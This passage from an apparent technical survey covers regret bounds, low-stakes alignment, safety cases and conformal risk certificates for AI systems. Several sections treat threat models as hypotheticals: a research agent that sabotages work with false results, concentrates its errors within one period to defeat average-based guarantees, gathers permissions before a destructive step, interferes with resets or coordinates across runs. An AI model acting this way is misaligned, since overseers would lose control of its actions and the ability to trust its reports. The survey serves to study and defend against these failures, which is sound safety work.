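Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a catastrophe has a loss of 1,000,000. For ten rules and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107 million, enough for 107 more catastrophes than the best rule would have caused. The bound exceeds the loss from a single catastrophe from the first round onwards, so it never rules one out. Over longer sequences, the bound falls per round but rises in total, reaching 1,073 catastrophes after a million rounds. If one of the ten rules never makes an error, the stronger bound from the section on regret applies, but it still allows an expected loss of 4.6 million.

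The rescaling also slows learning from ordinary errors. When losses are divided by 1,000,000, a rule that has made 10,000 more ordinary errors than another still has 99.96% of the other's weight, so Hedge learns almost nothing until a rule causes a catastrophe.

If losses have no upper limit, a single action can make the expected regret infinite. Liaw and Plaut study a learner that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward can fall by at most L per unit of distance from them.

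Suppose L is 1, and the first input lies at distance 2 with probability 1/2, at distance 4 with probability 1/4, at distance 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each case adds 1 to the average distance, which is therefore infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, a learner that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut note that the proof also covers learners that commit with some constant probability or that first abstain for a fixed number of rounds. Standard algorithms for learning from one's own actions fall into this group, because they begin by trying every action at least once.

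The theorem applies only when inputs are sometimes extremely far from anything familiar. If the average distance is finite, the expected loss from the first attempt is finite too, but it may still be more than the learner could later recover.

### Sums and products

Regret bounds add up the losses of all rounds, but the probability of avoiding a catastrophe is a product. If p_t is the probability of a catastrophe in round t, given that none has happened before, then

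chance of no catastrophe = (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_T).

This follows from the chain rule of probability, so the rounds don't have to be independent. With p_t = 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds, the average failure rate is only 1%, but the chance of no catastrophe is about 2 × 10^−44. A 99% chance of no catastrophe in 10,000 rounds requires a failure probability of about one in a million per round.

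The chance of no catastrophe is always at least 1 − S and at most e^(−S), where S = p_1 + … + p_T is the sum of the failure probabilities, so the total matters rather than the average. The table shows these bounds for totals that grow at different rates.

| Total failure probability S | Chance of no catastrophe, T = 10,000 | Chance of no catastrophe, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| √T | at most 4 × 10^−44 | at most 5 × 10^−435 |
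| ln T | at most 0.01% | at most 0.0001% |
| 1 | at most 37% | at most 37% |
| 1/√T | at least 99% | at least 99.9% |

If the failure probabilities over T rounds add up to √T or ln T, their average goes to zero as T grows, but a catastrophe becomes almost certain. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero. The calibration and regret bounds in the earlier sections grow at least as fast as ln T in the worst case, except for mistake bounds that assume a perfect rule, and those don't go to zero either.

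Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but a sublinear regret bound on that sum still allows the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe to fall far below the comparator's. Plaut and colleagues mention work that takes this approach and gets sublinear bounds. If the learner's regret on the sum is R, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−R) times the comparator's. A regret of ln T, which would be excellent by the usual standard, leaves the learner with 1/10,000 of the comparator's chance after 10,000 rounds.

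Some irreversible harm accumulates over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the product for the chance of a single catastrophe and a sum for total irreversible damage. The goal in both cases is subconstant regret.

The paper also notes that we can observe whether a catastrophe has happened, but not its probability, so a clean record is weak evidence, like the audits without a failure in the previous section. If rounds are independent, a system with a 0.03% chance of failure in each round has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe. Even if it does, its chance of completing the next 10,000 is still only 5%. Ruling out a failure probability above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million clean rounds. No number of clean rounds is enough if an adversary can wait before causing a failure.

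### Low stakes

Average performance is enough when no small number of decisions can do much harm. *Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) calls such a situation low-stakes, and proposes it as an easier setting in which to first solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The condition is demanding because, among other things, it requires that no AI system be able to corrupt its own training or seize resources from people before retraining can correct it.

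The formal definition uses three quantities.

- U_t(y) is the expected utility if the AI gives output y in round t and behaves as an aligned system would in every later round.
- ρ is the largest possible difference between U_t(y) and U_t(y′) for any two outputs, which limits the harm that one decision can do.
- k is the delay in rounds before the system has been retrained on what happened.

The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. The product ρk is the damage that can happen before retraining has any effect, and Christiano says the goal makes sense only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake.

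Suppose a company's chatbot grants refunds of up to $200, handles 5,000 requests a week and is retrained weekly. Then ρk is $1 million, which a large company can bear. If the chatbot can instead make payments of up to $10 million, ρk is $50 billion. The chatbot may be the same in both cases, so the stakes depend on its permissions as much as on its abilities.

The bound is loose for this chatbot. Over a year of 260,000 requests, ρk√T is about $510 million, but the chatbot can lose at most $52 million. Leaving out constants, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after k² = 25 million requests, or 96 years. Delayed learning can do better in theory. If k copies of the learner take turns, as in El Halabi and Brandt's version of ACI, each handles T/k rounds with a regret of order ρ√(T/k). The total regret is of order ρ√(kT), or about $7 million for the year.

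### The gradient-descent argument

Christiano argues that a perfect training objective and continual training are enough in a low-stakes setting. The argument is simplest for k = 1.

1. The utility of taking aligned decisions throughout is the starting point. The utility actually achieved is the end point. The regret is the difference between them.
2. U_t already assumes aligned behaviour after round t. The utility expected just before the next decision, if that decision is aligned too, is therefore the utility that the last decision left behind.
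3. The regret is then the sum, over all rounds, of the difference in U_t between the aligned output and the actual output. If three decisions reduce the achievable utility from 100 to 98, leave it at 98 and reduce it to 93, the losses of 2, 0 and 5 add up to the total regret of 7.
4. The sum has the form of an ordinary online learning problem with losses of at most ρ per round. Online gradient descent on these losses has a regret of order ρ√T if the losses are convex and the aligned comparator is fixed.

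The second and third steps matter because they count a decision's lasting consequences as part of its loss. The argument therefore allows for irreversible mistakes, provided ρ is still small when their effects are included. The learner also doesn't have to anticipate new kinds of input. When inputs change, it performs badly for a while and then adapts, and the low-stakes condition limits the harm done in the meantime.

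The fourth step has a gap because neural network losses are not convex, and nobody has a general proof that gradient descent has low regret on them. Christiano replies that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, this holds back aligned and unaligned systems alike. The relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find, and any satisfactory alignment method already needs an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. Christiano adds that the experiments known at the time were broadly consistent with this, and offers to change position if new ones are not.

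The reply makes low regret plausible but doesn't give a number, so an operator can't use it to estimate the harm to expect over 10,000 rounds. It also depends on aligned models being about as easy to find as others, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to establish.

The comparator also changes, because the aligned version of a model changes whenever the model does. Christiano suggests either using related methods that compare a learner with the best transformed version of itself, or comparing the learner only with the most capable aligned model at the end of training.

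Another problem is that nobody can compute the utilities U_t, since whether a decision was right may depend on facts that emerge years later. Christiano therefore asks only that the system do as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people believe at the time, instead of on every possible sequence. That gives up the main attraction of online learning, since an adversary can look for situations in which those beliefs are wrong.

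### A safety case that relies on low stakes

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a setting where an AI company uses an AI agent for research on AI. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example with false results. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

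The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in a data centre with no outside connection. It sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The company trains the agent by debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge picks the winner. This training continues during deployment. If debate works as hoped, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small share ε of cases. The final step is to show that effective sabotage would take at least Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in one period.

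Debate doesn't provide a perfect training signal, so a share ε′ of errors survives even when training has gone well. Buhl and colleagues give the resulting regret bound as

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The second term grows in proportion to T. With k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million rounds. After that the second is larger, so more rounds no longer push the average loss towards zero.

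The final step also needs more than a low long-run error rate. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes ten bad actions in the same period. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one period is about one in ten million. But an agent that deliberately concentrates its errors can take no bad actions for nine periods and ten in the tenth, and its long-run error rate is still 0.1%. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about what each error achieves, but their argument also needs the limit on errors to hold within every period, not just on average.

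### Small harms that add up

Decisions that are each low-stakes can still add up to great harm. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if people don't understand what it is doing. If each day's decisions destroy 0.1% of the remaining value of something, about 37% is left after 1,000 days.

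The reply is that the system should learn to stop if each day's loss enters the training objective. The regret bound with k = 1 is then about 3% of the original value over 1,000 days, ignoring constants. The objection is therefore about the quality of the feedback rather than the size of the harm. Christiano accepts this and sees getting a good objective as the main remaining difficulty in the low-stakes setting.

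Similar errors are especially hard to notice. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do alignment research, even correct pieces of research can add up to an overconfident safety assessment. It predicts that training will concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and that shared weights and training data will make those mistakes more correlated than the mistakes of different people. Suppose a company relies on 100 safety checks, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, a majority is almost never wrong. If the checks always fail together, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average error rate is 5% in both cases.

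### Harmless steps that lead to harm

A catastrophe may need a long series of steps, none of which does damage alone. The ordinary online learning model can't represent this because actions affect only the current round's payoffs, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes.

Suppose an agent can destroy a company's records only after it has collected 100 permissions. Under Christiano's definition, collecting a permission causes no loss, because U_t assumes that the agent behaves well from then on and would never misuse it. The entire loss comes from the last decision, to delete the records. So ρ equals the full loss from the catastrophe, and the situation is not low-stakes, however many steps come before. The definition classifies this case correctly, but training on U_t would provide no warning before the final step.

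The operator could instead count each permission as a harm 1/100 the size of the catastrophe. This lowers ρ by a factor of 100 and gives the learner something to learn from. But with k = 1, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is then about 100 such harms, which add up to one complete catastrophe. Counting permissions this way helps only if the agent can't keep the ones it has collected. If permissions expire every 12 hours, as everything does in Buhl and colleagues' data centre, the agent has to collect all 100 within one period. Buhl and colleagues concede that an agent might interfere with the resetting, or that separate runs of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

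*Influential Bandits* (2025) studies learners whose actions change the losses they face later. It shows that sublinear regret is generally impossible in this setting, using a counterexample in which choosing one option has irreversible consequences. In experiments on random instances, its method's regret grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds on average, but more slowly in some cases. The paper suggests that sublinear regret may be achievable when losses recover over time, letting the learner make up for bad choices.

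### Training that raises the stakes

The regret bound treats ρ as a constant, but the training meant to keep the system safe may also make it more capable. Buhl and colleagues list this as one way their argument could fail, since a more capable agent might find actions that achieve sabotage in fewer steps.

The effect can outweigh the benefit of more rounds. Suppose ρ doubles every million rounds. Between one million and eleven million rounds, √T grows by a factor of 3.3, which alone would shrink the average bound by the same factor. But ρ grows by a factor of 1,024, so the average bound ends up about 300 times larger. An operator may also raise ρ without changing the system, by giving it more access as its record improves.

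The operator can limit permissions, which keeps ρ down even if the system becomes more capable, and retrain more often, which lowers k. But a ρ that is low at the start of a deployment may not stay low, so the operator has to estimate it again after every round of training, which requires knowing what the new system can do.

### Whether deployed systems meet the condition

Buhl and colleagues consider it plausible that their research agent is low-stakes, because it can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre, and because they assume that it isn't extremely superhuman. They write that the claim "probably will not hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems", and they call their argument weak with current techniques.

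*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the AI company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low, while noting that the evidence could still support the earlier rating. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the report names "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as one of its three threat models.

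These ratings don't show that the stakes are low. Christiano's condition concerns how much harm a few decisions could do, while a risk rating also reflects how likely the model is to cause that harm. A model with access to critical systems can have a low risk rating because its developers trust it, but the low-stakes condition was meant to make such trust unnecessary.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives a reason to expect low stakes in many fields. It reports that predictions about criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment mostly rely on simple, decades-old statistical models, and that modern AI methods are absent. It cites safety as a major reason, since complex models are hard to test for every condition they might meet. If institutions are this cautious, ρ stays small because people don't give models the decisions that would make it large.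 But this evidence comes from established institutions' decisions about individuals, so we can infer little from it about AI agents inside AI companies, the case that worries Buhl and colleagues.

For high-stakes uses, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying something like online training to candidate actions before the system carries any out. An error among the candidates would be harmless, and the system could learn from it before acting. They hope generating many candidates would reduce regret further, but say this would only partly make up for losing the low-stakes condition, and that they are far from confident it will work.

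## Guarantees on the worst losses and at every moment

A small average loss is a weak guarantee when a few decisions can do serious damage, because thousands of harmless rounds can hide that damage in the average. If every loss still has a known upper limit, an operator can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as a limit on the average of the worst losses or a limit on the failure rate that holds at every moment instead of only in the long run.

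### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level β is the average loss over the worst 1 − β fraction of rounds, so β = 0.99 covers the worst 1%. Suppose a filter's loss is 0.02 in each of 9,900 rounds, 0.3 in each of 60 rounds and 1 in each of 40 rounds. Its average loss is about 0.026. The last two groups make up the worst 1% of rounds, so the CVaR is their average loss, 0.58.

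Computing the CVaR this way means sorting all the losses at the end. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev (1999), who wanted to reduce the risk of high losses in investment portfolios, found a formula that avoids the sorting. If R_t is the loss in round t, and (x)_+ stands for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, then

CVaR = minimum over c of [c + (average of (R_t − c)_+) / (1 − β)].

The number c separates ordinary rounds from bad ones. For β = 0.99, the expression in brackets is c plus 100 times the average amount by which losses exceed c. In the example, c = 0 gives 2.56 and c = 1 gives 1. Any c between 0.02 and 0.3 gives the minimum, 0.58.

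*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) uses past examples to control the CVaR, but it requires exchangeable losses that change in only one direction as the system becomes more cautious. ACI needs no such assumption, but its proof doesn't work for the CVaR. Each ACI update depends only on that round's error, so adding up the updates gives the total number of errors. The CVaR can't be added up over rounds in this way, because whether a loss of 0.3 counts towards it depends on how many larger losses there are, including later ones. For example, if 100 losses of 1 fall in the first 5,000 of 10,000 rounds and all other losses are 0, the CVaR at β = 0.99 is 1 for the first half, 0 for the second half and 1 for the whole sequence.

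### Learning the cutoff

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, turn the problem back into a sum by having the learner guess c as it goes. The learner also has a setting λ, from 0 (strictest) to 1 (most permissive). With losses between 0 and 1 and a target CVaR of α, each round works as follows:

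1. The learner acts with setting λ_t and observes the loss R_t.
2. It computes a surrogate loss, s_t = c_t + (R_t − c_t)_+ / (1 − β).
3. It moves the setting to λ_{t+1} = λ_t − γ(s_t − α).
4. It picks as c_{t+1} the cutoff that would have made the total surrogate loss so far smallest, after adding a penalty for straying from 1/2. The penalty matters less and less as rounds accumulate.

The third step applies the update from conformal decision theory to the surrogate loss. Rare large losses change λ sharply. For example, if β = 0.99, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, c = 0.05 and λ = 1, a loss of 1 gives a surrogate loss of 95.05 and lowers λ to about −3.75. After that, λ rises by at most 0.005 per round, so it stays below 0 for at least 750 rounds.

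The proof uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which implies that the average surrogate loss of the best fixed cutoff in hindsight equals the CVaR. The learner's average surrogate loss is therefore the CVaR plus the regret of its cutoffs, divided by T. Chen and colleagues show that this regret, whether positive or negative, is at most of order √T in size. The limit on negative regret matters because a very negative regret would let the CVaR be much larger than the learner's average surrogate loss.

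Second, the updates of λ have to keep the average surrogate loss near α. ACI's level can't fall more than one step below 0, but λ can. If c_t is above α, the surrogate loss exceeds α even when the actual loss is 0, so λ keeps falling even though the learner can't be any more cautious. The regret bound limits how long this can go on.

The result is that, on every sequence,

CVaR ≤ α + C/√T,

even if the adversary chooses each loss after seeing λ_t. The theorem does assume that the loss takes its smallest possible value whenever λ is below 0. A filter can meet this condition by giving no answer.

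### The constant

For the worst 1% of rounds, the leading term of the bound on the average surrogate loss is

99 × (3/4 + 25) / √T ≈ 2,549/√T.

Passing from the surrogate loss to the CVaR adds at most 3% to this, and the remaining terms shrink like 1/T. Since no loss exceeds 1, a bound of 1 or more gives no information. The table gives the leading term for different tails.

| Worst share of rounds | Constant | Excess over target, T = 10,000 | Excess over target, T = 1,000,000 | Rounds for an excess of 0.05 |
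|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.7 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 75,000 |
| 5% | 109 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 4.8 million |
| 1% | 2,549 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.6 billion |
| 0.1% | 250,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 trillion |

Much of this may be slack in the proof. Chen and colleagues show that at β = 0.99, every method of choosing cutoffs has regret of at least about 4√T on some sequence, while theirs has at most about 74√T. The rest of the 2,549 comes from limiting how low λ can go, and they don't show that this part is necessary.

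A cruder method has a much better bound. Setting c = 0 in the formula shows that the CVaR is never larger than the average loss divided by 1 − β. An operator who wants a CVaR of at most 0.1 over the worst 1% can therefore use conformal decision theory to hold the average loss at 0.001. If λ starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.05, the total loss over T rounds exceeds 0.001T by at most 11. The CVaR then exceeds 0.1 by at most 1,100/T, or 0.0011 after a million rounds, under the same assumption about settings below 0.

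The crude method is too cautious. Suppose every ordinary round has a loss of 0.02 and no round has a higher one. The CVaR is 0.02, well below the target, but the average loss is 20 times too high, so the crude method would have to keep the system at its safest setting about 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues' method learns a cutoff near 0.02 and lets the system run.

### Toxic answers and stock portfolios

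Chen and colleagues tested their method on answers from Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, a small language model. In each round, a filter scored several candidate answers to a prompt and withheld every one with a toxicity score above λ_t. The loss was the highest true toxicity among the remaining candidates, or 0 if none remained. An existing classifier supplied the "true" scores in place of human raters, and the filter used a version of that classifier retrained on biased data.

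The candidates' toxicity followed a stable pattern in one scenario, rose gradually in a second, and rose with sudden jumps in a third. With a target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of rounds, the CVaR settled close to 0.1 in all three. A fixed threshold, calibrated on 1,000 samples, kept the CVaR far below the target by withholding many more answers. The toxicity schedule did not respond to the filter, so these tests involved only an oblivious adversary. They also covered tails of 10% to 25% of rounds, where the constants are fairly small.

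The other test divided money between the S&P 500 stock index and 10-year US Treasury bonds on each trading day from 1991 to 2025. The setting λ_t was the fraction held in stocks, and the target was an average loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. The CVaR, measured over moving windows of 180 days, stayed close to 1%. It rose modestly around the dot-com crash, the 2008 crisis and the turbulence after 2020, and the method reduced the fraction held in stocks each time.

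The theorem would have allowed a far worse result. If daily losses can range from −12% to 12%, the leading term for about 8,800 trading days is 3.5 percentage points, so the bound is at least 4.5%. Strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to this test, because the portfolio held only bonds when λ fell below 0, and bonds also lose money on some days.

### Certificates that hold at every moment

A CVaR bound still describes a whole sequence, but some operators need a guarantee that holds throughout it. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose AI assistant answers clinical questions. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and citations. An early cluster of failures breaches the contract even if later answers pass. The hospital also keeps retraining the model on its own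 cases.

Conformal Selective Acting (CSA) gives each answer a risk score and releases it only if the score is at or below a threshold. It uses a threshold only after collecting enough evidence that it is safe. The evidence is an e-process, the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets against a claim and can't expect to gain if the claim is true. For CSA, the claim is that at least 5% of the answers at or below the threshold fail the check.

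1. Each of 15 possible thresholds gets its own gambler, with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each result, the gambler chooses a stake b. If the threshold would have released the answer, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + 0.05b when the answer passes the check and by 1 − 0.95b when it fails.
3. Once a gambler's wealth reaches 150, CSA certifies that threshold.
4. CSA uses the most permissive certified threshold. Until there is one, it withholds every answer.

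If exactly 5% of answers fail, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × (1 + 0.05b) + 0.05 × (1 − 0.95b) = 1, and with more failures it is below 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and can't expect to gain has at most a 1/150 chance of ever reaching 150. The chance of certifying any of the 15 thresholds while it is unsafe is therefore at most 15 × 1/150 = 10%. Because the inequality holds at all times simultaneously, the operator may look at the results after every answer and act as soon as there is enough evidence. An ordinary confidence bound for a fixed sample size doesn't allow this, since each extra check is another opportunity to get a good result by chance.

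CSA sets the stake to the gap between 5% and the failure rate observed so far, divided by 0.95². Under a 5% budget, certification then takes roughly this many answers:

| True failure rate | Answers before certification |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 5,100 |
| 4% | 46,000 |

Reducing the gap from three percentage points to one makes certification nine times slower. Khosravi and Huo prove that no method can avoid this kind of slowdown.

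Their main theorem bounds the failure rate among released answers at every moment simultaneously. With the settings above, there is at least an 80% probability that this rate never exceeds the budget plus an allowance. The allowance is large at first and shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of released answers. Even for a single moment chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality at 90% confidence gives an allowance of about 11 percentage points after 100 answers and about 1 point after 10,000.

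### What the certificates assume

Unlike ACI, CSA assumes that an answer in each round has some probability of failing, given everything that has happened so far. The proof also needs three conditions. The operator must fix the model and the risk score before seeing the round's result, so retraining is allowed only between rounds. Stricter thresholds must never have higher failure rates than looser ones. Finally, a safe threshold must stay safe, or become less safe only by an amount the operator has allowed for.

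An adversary can break the last condition by sending easy questions until CSA certifies a permissive threshold, and then sending only questions that the model answers confidently and wrongly. In the basic version of CSA, certificates are permanent, so the system keeps releasing answers no matter how many are wrong. By contrast, ACI with a 10% target and the usual step size would output the full set after 23 misses.

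Another version of CSA revokes all certificates at set times. Khosravi and Huo suggest doing this every 1,000 to 2,000 rounds when conditions shift moderately. Under a 5% budget, that leaves almost no time to release anything, because earning a certificate takes about 1,800 answers even with a perfect record.

CSA also needs the check's result for every answer, including those it withholds. If it checks only a random tenth of the answers, it should take ten times as long to produce a certificate. In a test on mathematics problems, the first certificate arrived after 705 rounds instead of 70. The failure rate also exceeded the budget at some point in 6 of 20 runs, compared with 1 of 20 when CSA checked every answer.

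### Results of Conformal Selective Acting

Khosravi and Huo replayed questions from eight benchmarks in fields such as medicine, finance and law, with six budgets from 5% to 30% and ten runs for each combination. Once 500 answers had been released, the failure rate among released answers stayed within the budget in all 480 runs. On medical exam questions, 31.5% of the underlying model's answers failed. With a 20% budget, CSA released 39.4% of the answers, and 11.4% of those released failed. ACI released 75.2%, of which 23.2% failed, though ACI was not designed to control failures among released answers only.

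Each run repeated the same questions 30 times in shuffled order, which favoured CSA's assumptions. CSA released no answers in 15 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and budget. In 16 tests with reordered questions, for example from easy to hard, CSA again never exceeded the budget, but it released no answers in 9. ACI released answers in all 16 and exceeded the budget in 15.

Khosravi and Huo also ran CSA in five tests, using four models that they kept retraining during the tests, and reported no violations in 100 runs. But in the mathematics test, the failure rate among released answers reached 57.7% at its worst, against a budget of 40%. This didn't count as a violation because the limit for that test included the theorem's allowance.

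*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) extends certificates of this kind from pass-or-fail checks to any loss that stays between 0 and a maximum B and moves in only one direction as the threshold increases. It controls the expected loss in one fixed population, so it doesn't cover an adversary who changes the population.

Gamblers can also bet against the claim that an output is safe, and a monitor can raise an alarm when their wealth gets high. The guarantee then limits false alarms instead of missed failures. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared such monitors with a simple threshold on a verifier's score, calibrated on past examples that must be exchangeable with the new ones. On mathematics solutions by Mistral-7B, which solved 26% of the problems, the betting monitor whose guarantee is meant to hold at every moment exceeded its false-alarm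 limit when that limit was 5% or 10%. This may be because it bets using probability densities estimated from the calibration data, and those estimates can be wrong. It also caught wrong solutions later than the threshold did, which typically raised the alarm about halfway through a solution.

### Excluding a single failure

Both approaches need losses with a known maximum. An e-process needs one because an unlimited loss could cost the gambler more than their entire wealth, and the CVaR bound grows in proportion to the largest possible loss. Even with a known maximum, both allow losses of that size. For example, a CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 1% of a million rounds permits 1,000 losses of 1, and they may all come at the start.

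An operator could try to exclude a single failure by shrinking the tail to one round. With β = 1 − 1/T, the CVaR is the largest loss in the sequence. But the leading term of Chen and colleagues' bound is then about T^1.5/4, or 250,000 after 10,000 rounds, which is uninformative because losses cannot exceed 1. A better proof wouldn't help, because an adversary who sees the learner's setting λ_t can cause a loss of 1 whenever that setting is 0 or higher.

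If CSA's budget were cut to 0.01%, CSA would need about 500 million answers without a failure to certify anything under its own staking rule. Using the largest stake CSA allows would reduce this to about 100,000. The certificate would still permit one failure in 10,000 released answers, plus the allowance, and the hospital's check counts a fatal dosage the same as a wrong citation.

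## Learning when a mistake cannot be undone

In every method so far, the learner finds out which actions are bad by seeing some of them go wrong. When the first bad action is fatal, that information comes too late, so the learner has to get it elsewhere or do nothing.

### Heaven or Hell

Liaw and Plaut state the Heaven or Hell problem with unlimited rewards, but it is just as hard with limited ones. In the version in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the learner chooses between two untried actions in round 1. One leads to a state with a reward of 1 in every later round, the other leads to a state with a reward of 0, and the learner can never leave either state. Over 10,000 rounds, the wrong choice loses a total reward of 9,999. A learner that can only guess loses about 5,000 on average, and experience doesn't help because there is nothing left to decide after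 round 1.

External regret barely reflects this mistake. All actions in Hell are equally bad, so a learner stuck there counts as doing as well as possible.

Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assuming that every error can be repaired, for example because the environment resets after each attempt. A smaller body of work assumes the learner knows in advance which actions are dangerous. The remaining option is to let the learner discover this safely.

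### Harmless practice

In *Learning with catastrophes*, Paul Christiano (2016) proposed a general model of catastrophic failure that "avoids being obviously impossible". One approach he considered was training against a red team that searches for inputs on which the system would fail, but he doubted that this could work on its own.

A forum post, *Online Learning 2*, describes a related idea from Jessica Taylor. The learner must choose one of several policies to deploy permanently. It may first fail freely in an exploration phase, because the failures happen in simulation or because people only evaluate the proposed actions.

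Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures. Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about three million tests without a failure. The post therefore draws test inputs from a guess about where the failures lie. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that, for some known constant a, it gives every input at least 1/a of that input's probability among the policy's true failures. With a = 100, each test has at least a 1 in 100 chance of hitting a failure if the policy has any, so about 300 tests without a failure are enough, however rare failures are in ordinary use.

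According to the post, such a guess may be very hard to find, since it has to hold for every policy under consideration. The exploration phase also has to be harmless, which it isn't if the system can escape from its simulation. The idea extends to adversarially chosen inputs, provided the learner can turn any round into a harmless test and its risk estimates are never too low. The regret and the number of tests over T rounds then grow like T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants.

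### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues drop the practice phase and give the learner a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In each round the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs across all rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The learner never observes a payoff.

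The regret is the mentor's probability of getting through all T rounds safely minus the learner's. If the mentor's probability is 99% and the regret is 0.01, the learner's is 98%. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question to go to zero as T grows.

The total risk can shrink as the number of rounds T grows, even though each extra round adds an opportunity to fail. This is because the learner knows T in advance and behaves more carefully from the first round when T is larger.

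The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation, which means that advice for one input is nearly as good for a similar one. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on input x and μ_t(x, y) for the payoff of action y. Then for all inputs x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

With L = 1, following advice given for an input 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point to the risk in that round.

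### Why occasional questions are not enough

Even with local generalisation, a learner that asks its mentor for help a sublinear number of times can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof uses random inputs and two actions.

1. The inputs are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The adversary divides this range into f sections of equal length and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is right there.
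2. The right action carries no risk. The risk of the wrong one is L times the distance from the input to the nearest end of its section, so it is at most L/(2f). This respects local generalisation, because any input in another section is at least as far away as the nearest end.
3. A question reveals the right action in one section and says nothing about the others. After Q questions, at least f − Q sections are still unknown, and the learner can only guess there.
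4. The adversary makes f much larger than Q but much smaller than T. Since f is larger than Q, the learner guesses almost everywhere. Since f is smaller than T, the small risks of the wrong guesses add up to about LT/(8f), which grows without limit.

With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 sections never get a question. The learner is therefore wrong in about 450,000 rounds, each with an average catastrophe risk of 1/40,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so the probability of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

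A suitable f exists whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T, so the worst-case regret tends to 1, its maximum. The theorem holds even if the learner knows L and all the inputs beforehand. The adversary can't use as many sections as there are rounds, because each wrong guess would then carry too little risk. With L = 1, a learner that was wrong every time would still survive with probability at least about 61%.

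In slides for the 2025 conference where they presented the work, Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products. Under this definition, regret is no longer capped at 1, and the same construction makes it grow without limit.

### Hedge with questions

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the policy to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, or it has a finite VC dimension and the adversary is smoothed, meaning the adversary can't concentrate its inputs too heavily on a small region. Their algorithm works as follows, where n is the number of input dimensions and ε is a small number chosen in advance.

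1. Make a finite list of policies that stands in for the whole class. With Littlestone dimension d, a list of at most (eT/d)^d policies is enough to include, for any sequence of T inputs, one that agrees with the mentor throughout.
2. In each round, with probability 1/√(εT), ask the mentor and reduce the Hedge weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Otherwise, draw a policy according to the weights and see which action it proposes. Among the recorded inputs for which the mentor chose that same action, find the nearest one.
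4. If it is more than ε^(1/n) away, ask the mentor and record the answer. If not, take the proposed action.

Whether a case is familiar therefore depends on the action the policy proposes. If the mentor treated a hundred similar patients, a new patient is familiar when the policy proposes treatment, but may be unfamiliar when it proposes sending the patient home.

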